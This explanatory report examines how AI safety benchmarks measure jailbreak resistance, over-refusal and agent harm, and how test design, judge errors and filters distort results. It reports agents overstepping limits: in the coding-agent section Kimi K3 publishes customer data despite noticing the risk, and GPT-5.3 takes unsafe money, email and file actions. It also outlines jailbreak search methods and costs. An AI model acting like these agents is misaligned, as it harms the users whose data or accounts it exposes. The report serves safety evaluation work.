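At the error rates measured in the trial, the judge would rate only 70.3% of replies safe even if all of them were. The models scored 79.89% on the original requests, so the judge must have made fewer false alarms there than in the trial, whose examples used jailbreaks. If the trial's error rates apply to the jailbreak half of the benchmark, the reported 60.07% corresponds to a true safe rate of about 81%. Some of the 20-point gap between the two reported scores may come from the judge being stricter about replies to jailbreaks.

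The jailbreaks probably made the models less safe, since the most effective methods lowered scores far more than the weakest. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. MLCommons warns that the judge's error rates make this version unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

A judge can also favor some models over others. Ma and colleagues scored most of the text and image-reading tests with Qwen3Guard, which is from the same family as Qwen3-VL. They also used a Qwen model to remove easy questions from three of their benchmarks. Qwen3Guard might have raised Qwen3-VL's score by scoring replies in a familiar style more leniently, while the filtering might have lowered it by removing the questions that Qwen models handle well. The published results don't show how large either effect was.

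### From one attempt to many

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has figures for much newer models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports on 54 models for chemical weapons and 54 for biological weapons, using jailbreaks that consist of either one message or a whole conversation. Its score is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, so lower is better. These are its results for three models from November 2026:

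| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These numbers are far lower than the failure rates in the Fudan-led tests, but the difference can't be used to measure how much models improved during 2026, since the requests, attacks and judges all differ. Companies have also concentrated their strongest safeguards on weapons, whereas the Fudan-led tests covered many other harms.

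With the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the two extreme chemical figures become:

| Attempts | At 1.4% per attempt | At 5.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 7% | 25% |
| 20 | 25% | 69% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% |

Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to fail on one attempt, but less than three times as likely to fail at least once in 20. After 100 attempts, both will probably have failed at least once.

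The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, but in practice they aren't.

Some requests are much harder to get through than others. If a model's 5.7% success rate came from a small group of requests that always work while the rest never do, someone who picked one request at random and kept repeating it would have a 5.7% chance of success however many times they tried. The results for GPT-5.2 show a milder form of this. Six of the 100 requests failed under all 30 attacks, but practically none would have if each attack had independently had a 54.26% chance of failing. However, Ma and colleagues used different judges for the two figures.

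Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent the average of about 1,260 messages would almost certainly have achieved a break. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did so, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Skill isn't the only possible explanation, because many of the others may have given up after a few messages, and successful attackers can reuse what worked.

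People can learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed, but account bans and new filters make success less likely. A given person's true chance could therefore be much higher or lower than 25% or 69%, so these figures are best read as a warning about repeated attempts.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) similarly criticizes older benchmarks, including HarmBench and AILuminate, for testing with single messages, which understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. Cisco also sells AI security products, but its point holds because repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. FAR.AI, a research organization, instead estimates the dollar cost of a reliable attack in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

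### Why refusing everything shouldn't win

A chatbot that refused every message would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on many safety tests. In the first text test by Ma and colleagues, it would score 100% on four of the five benchmarks and fail only BBQ, which requires it to pick an answer. It would also have no resilience gap.

A fair test therefore also needs harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, with similar prompts that are unsafe. The set can detect both models that refuse too many harmless prompts because of alarming words and models that answer everything.

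OR-Bench takes the same approach on a larger scale, and its full set has about 80,000 prompts. In the smaller version on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, 26 models each received 150 sensitive but harmless prompts and 150 toxic ones. It detects refusals by looking for typical phrases. This is quick and gives the same result every time, but it can miss a refusal in unusual wording or count a polite apology as one.

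*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1, the newest attempt to balance how often a model refuses harmful requests against how often it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built the index from four public tests and one of its own that uses common jailbreak techniques. For each kind of harm, the index averages the two rates, with more weight on refusals.

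The weight given to refusing harmful requests and to answering harmless ones can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses everything, while model B refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones. A leads by 100% to 95% on refusals of harmful requests alone. B leads by 96.5% to 50% in an average with equal weights. If refusals had 99% of the weight, A would lead again. No weighting is neutral, because the choice depends on how much harm an unsafe answer does compared with an unnecessary refusal.

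Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that serve no legitimate purpose. The index covers offensive hacking, child safety, self-harm, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones, but leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but they may be a poor guide to how products handle requests for help with a scam or dual-use questions.

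### When a test finds no difference

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) tested whether the differences between models were larger than chance would explain. The study sent 84 prompts to each of ten versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini through one endpoint (a connection point for software). The prompts included harmful requests, harmless ones that looked sensitive, and some harmful requests in a different format, but no serious jailbreaks.

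The study's overall score gives 45% of the weight to avoiding harmful help, 25% to being useful on harmless requests, 15% to offering a safe alternative when refusing, and 15% to not over-refusing. A model that refused everything and offered no alternatives would score 0.45. The eight versions with enough data scored between 0.84 and almost 1. None over-refused on the harmless prompts the judges managed to score.

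The more pairs of models a tester compares, the more likely it is that at least one difference will appear by chance. With 21 independent comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 66%. Eslamimehr therefore used a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After this correction, no tested difference between the Claude or Gemini versions and GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 remained statistically significant. The only significant differences involved the small models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which scored lower mostly because they were less useful and offered fewer safe alternatives.

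The study was too small to show whether the larger models were equally safe. Only 449 of the AI judges' 1,588 planned judgments succeeded, and in some comparisons, two models had just one scored prompt in common for a given kind of harm. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.998, a gap that could well be real but is unconfirmed.

The lack of jailbreaks also limits what the study can show. On a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful help, all eight versions averaged 0.033 or less. When nearly every model handles the requests well, the test does little to distinguish them. Stanford AIMS Lab marks HarmBench as saturated for a similar reason, and does the same for XSTest. A saturated test can still identify an unusually bad new model but is a poor way to choose among good ones.

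### Prompts that models may have seen

Public benchmarks have another weakness. A model's training data may include the test requests, sometimes along with discussions of how a model should respond. The model may then refuse those exact requests but still help when someone rewords them. A developer can also deliberately tune its safeguards to a well-known test.

Gray Swan keeps its prompts private for this reason. MLCommons splits the requests for its main safety benchmark into a practice set, which developers can use, and a hidden set for official scores. But Goel and colleagues drew the requests for their early jailbreak benchmark from the practice set, so developers may already have trained some models on them. That would tend to raise scores on the original requests more than on the disguised ones, making the resilience gap look bigger.

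When prompts are private, outsiders can't check whether the requests are realistic or whether the judge scored the replies properly, so they have to trust the tester. Gray Swan partly makes up for this by using the same prompts on models from competing companies and running public contests to collect new attacks.

### Other languages

Most of the benchmarks are in English, but attackers can write in any language a model understands, and a model that scores well in English can fail almost completely in another language. Under one type of attack in the Fudan-led tests, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe replies 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. This is the most extreme result in the report and comes from a single attack, so it doesn't mean that Grok's safeguards usually fail in Chinese.

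Ma and colleagues also ran a test in 18 languages, in which the models acted as filters and judged whether prompts and replies were safe, rather than being asked for harmful help. Part of the material came from the test set for PolyGuard, a stand-alone filter that works in 17 languages. The rest came from the researchers' own set, based on the rules of different countries.

The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of a filter's alarms that are correct (*P*) and the share of harmful items it catches (*R*).

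F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect filter scores 1, and one that does badly on either rate scores low. On the PolyGuard prompts, the five models averaged between 0.81 and 0.85, with only small differences between languages. On prompts based on national rules, the averages ranged from 0.33 for Doubao 1.8 to 0.84 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher in Arabic (0.91) than in English (0.89), but only 0.74 in Japanese. Every model scored lower when judging replies against the same rules, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 0.38.

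These results are useful for companies that want to use a general model as a filter. They are weak evidence about refusals, because a model can recognize a harmful request when asked to classify it and still answer it in a conversation. The summary of this test lists Grok's average as 45.97%, which is probably a copying error because Grok has the same score in a separate test of regulatory compliance. Grok's detailed results average 61.75%, which puts it ahead of Doubao.

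### Testing without the app

Researchers rarely run shared benchmarks on the consumer app, because sending thousands of automated requests is much easier through the developer interface. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not cover platform-specific safeguards and that results in live products may differ.

The app may do better, as ChatGPT did in the audit by Steel and colleagues, or it may have weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't test. App users can upload files, let the chatbot search the web, or build on earlier conversations. Eslamimehr switched off tools, web access and conversation history, and gave each model only one try at each prompt.

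Even through the developer interface, a refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks the request first, so it can be unclear what a test has measured. Artificial Analysis distinguishes between the two, which helps predict how the model would behave elsewhere without the filter. The firm tests commercial models through their makers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models itself without any added filters. This realistically reflects what an attacker could reach, but it means the index compares some models with outside protection and others without it.

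When a safety filter blocked a request, Eslamimehr recorded an error, as for a technical failure, rather than a refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 had 17 errors of either kind in 84 calls, while both Gemini versions had none. If some of those errors were filter blocks, the study left out cases in which the safeguards worked.

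## Tests that compare one release with the next

Most published comparisons of one release with the next show that safety improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 models resist jailbreaks far better than the GPT-5 models did, and Claude Opus 4.8 causes harm in coding tasks much less often than Opus 4.6. But Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content rules more often than the model it replaced. GPT-5.3 also took about twice as many unsafe actions as GPT-5.2, even though its written answers were better.

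A developer can test both versions with the same prompts and judge, which removes some of the problems of comparing different companies' products. However, developers also drop tests that have become too easy and build new ones from the old model's failures, and both can distort the comparison.

### OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares several models on difficult conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The scores are the percentage of replies that kept to OpenAI's rules, without the product's filters. These are the results for four releases:

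| Kind of content | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 94.8% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Gore | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

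OpenAI concludes that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore, which covers gratuitously graphic content and has little to do with helping someone commit a crime. But the score for violent wrongdoing fell from each release to the next, by about four points in total. On these hard cases, replies did not generally become safer across the four releases.

Small test sets make individual changes hard to interpret. All the extremism scores are multiples of 1/53, which suggests a set of 53 conversations. GPT-5.5's drop from 100% to 92.5% would then mean four bad replies. If two equally safe models gave four bad replies between them, all four would come from the same model about 12% of the time, so the drop is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse.

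Hard test cases also don't measure how often ordinary users get a harmful reply. To estimate that, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labeled the results automatically. Only two categories changed by a statistically significant amount. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance threshold was lenient enough that, on average, one in ten unchanged categories would look changed. The method also can't measure how attackers would adapt to the new model, because users wrote the earlier messages in response to GPT-5.5.

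GPT-6 brought a much larger change. OpenAI compared two GPT-6 models with their predecessors, again without the product's filters:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused, severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Jailbreaks refused, moderate violence | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Safe replies, severe biology without the jailbreak set | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
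| Safe replies, cybersecurity chats | 92.8% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology prompts not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.5 at resisting these jailbreaks, but both GPT-6 models refused most of them. Specialist attackers have also needed longer to break successive models. However, both GPT-6 models scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol in the cybersecurity chats and refused harmless biology prompts slightly more often.

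### When the test favors the newer model

The jailbreak scores probably exaggerate the gap between generations, because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would break its older models. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on 10 of 100 prompts, independently of the other. On a test of the old model's ten failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that Astra gets to "move last".

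Astra might also have seen the same kinds of attack in training. To check, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. Even if all of Astra's failures on severe biology came from that half, it would still have refused 96.4% of those prompts, so familiarity with the training attacks can't explain most of the improvement. Astra also did better than its predecessors in a separate test, where attackers adjusted their messages to each model's replies throughout a conversation. *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model's worst-case score was still far from 100%.

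Developers also change their tests between releases. For GPT-6, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a file or web page to take control of the model, because recent models had almost perfect scores. For GPT-5.6, it merged its hate and harassment categories. The *GPT-5.2* system card explains that OpenAI had removed examples from a jailbreak test if all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled them safely.

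Removing easy prompts from a test lowers a model's score even if the model stays the same. If a model passes 95 of 100 prompts and the developer removes 80 that every model passes, the model's score falls from 95% to 75% (15 of 20). OpenAI therefore reruns older models when it publishes new scores, and warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards.

A grader's mistakes can also make a new release look worse than the one before it. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on the trimmed jailbreak test, but OpenAI traced some of the errors to its automatic grader.

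### Why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) is a rare case of a developer reporting a clear fall in its own safety scores. In automated tests, the model broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap had also grown since the preview version, which Google released in April 2025:

| Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash | April preview | General release |
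|---|---|---|
| Violations in replies to text | +4.1 points | +8.7 points |
| Violations in replies to images | +9.6 points | +12.9 points |
| Violations across several languages | −0.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +30.1 points | +33.5 points |

Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models to follow instructions better, and says they were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused. Its staff reviewed the flagged replies by hand and concluded that the extra violations were overwhelmingly false alarms or mild cases, mostly sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative writing such as historical fiction. Separate tests by evaluators outside the development team found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

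This explanation is plausible, but Google did not say how many of the flagged replies were false alarms and how many were real violations. The regression was largely a measurement error if most were false alarms. If most were mild violations, the model had become more permissive, though not necessarily more useful to criminals.

Google also published only the differences between violation rates, not the rates themselves. A rise of 8.7 points could mean an increase from 1% to 9.7%, which would make violations almost ten times as common, or from 40% to 48.7%, which would make them only about a fifth more common.

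Later Flash models did better. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that text violations fell 3.1 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a further fall of 3.9 points. The three changes add up to a 1.7-point worsening from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, but this sum is unreliable because Google revises its tests between cards.

The larger Pro models changed very little. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says the model "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety, but its text violations were 0.1 points higher, which is effectively a tie. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card reports that the model was safer than its predecessor but had slightly more unjustified refusals. Outside Google, the McGill audit by Steel and colleagues found that a newer Gemini was no safer than an older one.

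### Harm caused by coding agents

Outside researchers can compare releases from several companies on the same tasks. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs on their own. It has 212 tasks that contain a trap, such as a request to delete protected data or a software package that steals passwords. Programs, rather than another AI model, check whether the harm happened, for example by looking for the stolen password on a receiving server.

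A model that can't complete a task may look safe because it never reaches the step where it could cause harm. Feng and colleagues therefore paired every risky task with a harmless version, and counted the risky task only if the model completed the harmless version in all four attempts. A model failed a risky task if it caused harm in any of four attempts.

Each model worked through a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. These are the failure rates for older and newer models in the three harnesses that every model used, so lower is better:

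| Models compared | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.8 | 65.2% → 28.7% | 50.8% → 23.7% | 57.1% → 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4% → 60.8% | 66.5% → 56.5% | 64.1% → 57.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max → Qwen3.8-Max | 78.4% → 19.8% | 69.7% → 28.8% | 75.8% → 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 92.4% → 47.8% | 81.0% → 46.9% | 85.1% → 44.7% |

Every newer model did better in every harness, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was much smaller than the others.

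Only some of these tasks resemble malicious use. In direct attacks, the user asks for something prohibited or presents it as necessary for the job. In indirect attacks, someone else has planted misleading text in a file, a search result or a program's output, and the user may be the victim. Opus 4.8's failure rate was 40.4 points lower than Opus 4.6's on indirect attacks and 20.6 points lower on direct ones, so much of its progress was in protecting users from other people. The user in a direct attack can also be careless rather than malicious. In one task, the user wants customers' support files to be downloadable without a login so that staff can send links that work for anyone.

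The Qwen results may overstate the improvement. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, employs several of the researchers. The team also calibrated the tasks on the small Qwen3.5-4B, normally keeping a task only if that model fell into the trap but could complete the harmless version. This probably favored traps that also catch other Qwen3.5 models, much as OpenAI's jailbreak prompts targeted its older releases. This bias matters less for the Claude and GPT comparisons.

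The harness can make as much difference as a new model. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, failed 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In one attempt at the support-files task, Kimi K3 recognized that the change would expose customer data and considered pausing, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the files. In another attempt in the same harness, it stopped. A company could therefore make its coding product more or less safe by rewriting the hidden instructions, without changing the model. Feng and colleagues also switched off the permission checks in Codex and Claude Code, so both products may fail less often with their normal settings.

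### Better answers but riskier actions

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3 on written answers and on tool use, and got opposite results. GPT-5.3 failed less often on written answers (9.4%, compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.2). But when the models could use tools to move money, send email or change files, GPT-5.3 took an unsafe action in 16.8% of scenarios, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2.

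The first pair of figures measures overall answer quality, not just dangerous content. An answer failed if it scored below 7 out of 10 overall on eight qualities, including safety, transparency, inclusivity and helpfulness. Across all four models in the study, only 0.9% of answers fell short on safety, compared with 93.0% on transparency. A model could fail by giving harmless advice without explaining its reasoning.

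The two models' averages also cover different subjects. GPT-5.2 has no results for programming or customer support, because a content filter on the developer interface left too few usable answers. Programming was GPT-5.3's worst subject, with a failure rate of 29.4%. GPT-5.3 did better in all four subjects they shared, with an average failure rate of about 5%. The headline figures therefore understate its improvement on written answers.

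The tool-use result is more relevant to safeguards. Each model ran the same 400 scenarios, so the rates correspond to about 67 unsafe actions for GPT-5.3 and 32 for GPT-5.2, a difference much too large to be explained by chance. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 may be more willing to use tools generally because OpenAI designed it for coding work. If so, the same change would make it both more useful and more dangerous. The researchers' own product, which checks each action before the model carries it out, reduced the rates to 13.2% for GPT-5.3 and 5.2% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.3 still took more unsafe actions.

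OpenAI noticed a similar tendency in GPT-5.6, which went beyond what the user had asked for more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend. In simulated office work without instructions about when to ask permission, OpenAI recorded unintended harmful outcomes in 3.4% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable agents therefore don't necessarily cause more accidental harm. However, these tests measure only accidents, and an agent that avoids them may still help a user who wants to do harm.

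### The dispute over GPT-5 and GPT-4o

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was less safe than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Its researchers sent both models the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn writes in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful replies and to keep risky conversations going. Landymore adds in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that the problem was especially bad for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

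CCDH blamed safe completions, the approach that trains GPT-5 to give partial help. It argued that this approach was less effective than the older refusals and urged EU regulators to step in, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

That could be right, because a model that looks for something safe to say will answer some questions it would once have refused. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show which change was responsible. OpenAI's evidence for safe completions was strongest on dual-use questions, where partial help makes more sense than it does for someone in crisis, so both findings could be true. CCDH's prompts mainly concern harm to the user, so its results are weak evidence about fraud or attacks on others.

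OpenAI had also changed GPT-5 by the time the findings came out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the version of August 15 with that of October 3:

| Share of replies within the rules | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that a user intends self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

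CCDH published its findings eleven days after the second version's date, so its researchers had probably tested an earlier one. The improvement doesn't refute their results, because the first version's August scores left a lot of room for improvement and the October version still failed many of the tests.

### New filters around the same model

Most scores in system cards cover the model alone, so they can miss the biggest change in a release. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test, GPT-5.5 refused 57% of prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-5.6 Sol's full set of cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more activity than earlier ones, and much of the extra protection came from classifiers around the model. That figure measures blocked activity rather than attacks stopped, and OpenAI acknowledged that the new safeguards could get in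 the way of harmless users.

Companies can also loosen or tighten a product's safeguards without releasing a new model. Anthropic did so when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filters, and xAI has changed the restrictions on Grok's image tool. A test of the model without its filters would miss these changes.

### Different models under one name

In August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two models. ChatGPT's everyday chats used a new version, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the one from July. OpenAI distinguished them by month in its system card, but a tester who recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not know which model the results came from.

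Updates under one name can matter as much as a new release. OpenAI published these scores for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol that replaced it for some users:

| Share of replies within the rules | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
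| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant raised the model's score on sexual content involving minors by 16 points, far more than the difference between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol. A review of the original version would have been badly out of date within weeks, even though the product's name was the same.

GPT-5.6 Sol's lower self-harm score was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The test's simulated users may have been harder to handle than real ones, or the live trial may have missed rare failures. OpenAI planned to investigate the mismatch after launch.

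OpenAI announced all of these updates. If a company changed a model, a filter or a hidden instruction without announcing it, outsiders could detect the change only by sending the same prompts at regular intervals, with enough repeats to rule out chance. They would need to have started before the change, because they usually can't test a version that the company has withdrawn.

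## What it costs a skilled attacker to get through

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had jailbroken every model it had tried, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of its attack team (Davies, 2025). Some models took the team ten minutes and others took hours. A yes-or-no test would miss that difference, which matters to an attacker with limited time, money or patience.

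The cost of a universal jailbreak falls mostly on whoever finds it, because other people can then reuse it. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to break protects the public only until the jailbreak spreads, unless the company blocks it before then.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about ten minutes and the newer one in more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. This comparison covers only one pair of models. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes exclude the time other people spent finding that attack. However, the team keeps developing better attacks, and without those improvements it might have needed even longer to break the newer model.

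One model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The time needed to break different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In 2025 the testing company PRISM Eval reported that the difficulty of breaking models varied about 300-fold.

Davies attributes the progress to companies' spending on filters and training, rather than to smarter models. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions resisted attacks only slightly better. Science scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

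### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind FAR.AI's dollar estimates. FAR.AI ran the tests in June and July 2026 through the companies' developer interfaces. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software put together 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

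The team tested these candidates using a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, it first tried each candidate on eight requests per area. Candidates that worked on at least half of them were tried on 24 new requests, and those that met the same threshold again were tried on all 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one area.

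The team also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. These are the results for the four main models:

| Model | Plain requests answered at least once | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
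| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good at refusing plain requests, but only Gemini gave way to universal jailbreaks.

Expert attacks were much more effective than random search against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The dollar figures cover only the random search, so they probably overstate what an expert would spend on computing, but they leave out the expert's pay.

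Newer versions weren't necessarily safer. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. It found none for the two strongest models or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Why biology looked different

Biology was the only area in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted attack. Gemini's system blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, and Grok's blocked about 82%. Neither blocked any of the cyberattack requests at that stage.

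The scoring may also have missed some biology jailbreaks. A reply counted as harmful only if three automatic judges all flagged it. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 replies by hand and found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. If those rates applied to every candidate jailbreak, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

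In biology, the judges missed a third of the successful attacks. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the expert's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

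The $58 and $278 figures are the amount FAR.AI spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker may need only one, and most of the jailbreaks in a long list may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding a single reliable jailbreak and confirming that it works.

They imagine an attacker who tries candidates in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. Each survivor gets another 95 requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

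cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N* / *W*) × *D*.

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the average chance that a candidate survives the first eight requests. The expression in the first brackets is therefore the average number of attempts per candidate. *N* is the number of candidates in the pool and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing both stages, so *N*/*W* is roughly the number of candidates the attacker tries before one passes. *D*, which corrects for duplicates, equals 1 if the successful candidates are all different and rises if they resemble each other, because a cluster of near-copies is harder to hit at random than the same number of separate weaknesses.

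Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first stage, *N* is 1,000, *W* is 20 and *D* is 1.5. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and goes through about 50 candidates. Correcting for duplicates brings the cost to about $96.

These are FAR.AI's estimates for the two weaker models:

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
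| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The way cost is calculated can change which area looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks, its cheapest area by simple average. In the table, however, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four areas where Grok failed. The announcement also suggests that a $58 attack worked in every area, but the biology result contradicts this. The order of the models is more dependable, because Grok stayed cheaper to break than Gemini when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions.

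None of these figures is the full price of an attack, because they exclude the work of building FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so someone could pay $102 for a jailbreak that produces convincing but useless instructions.

### What zero successes can prove

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *W* is practically zero, so the formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead replaces *W* with 3 to get a lower bound, using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a fraction *p* of possible candidates worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates work, and that a random search would take more than 333 candidates on average.

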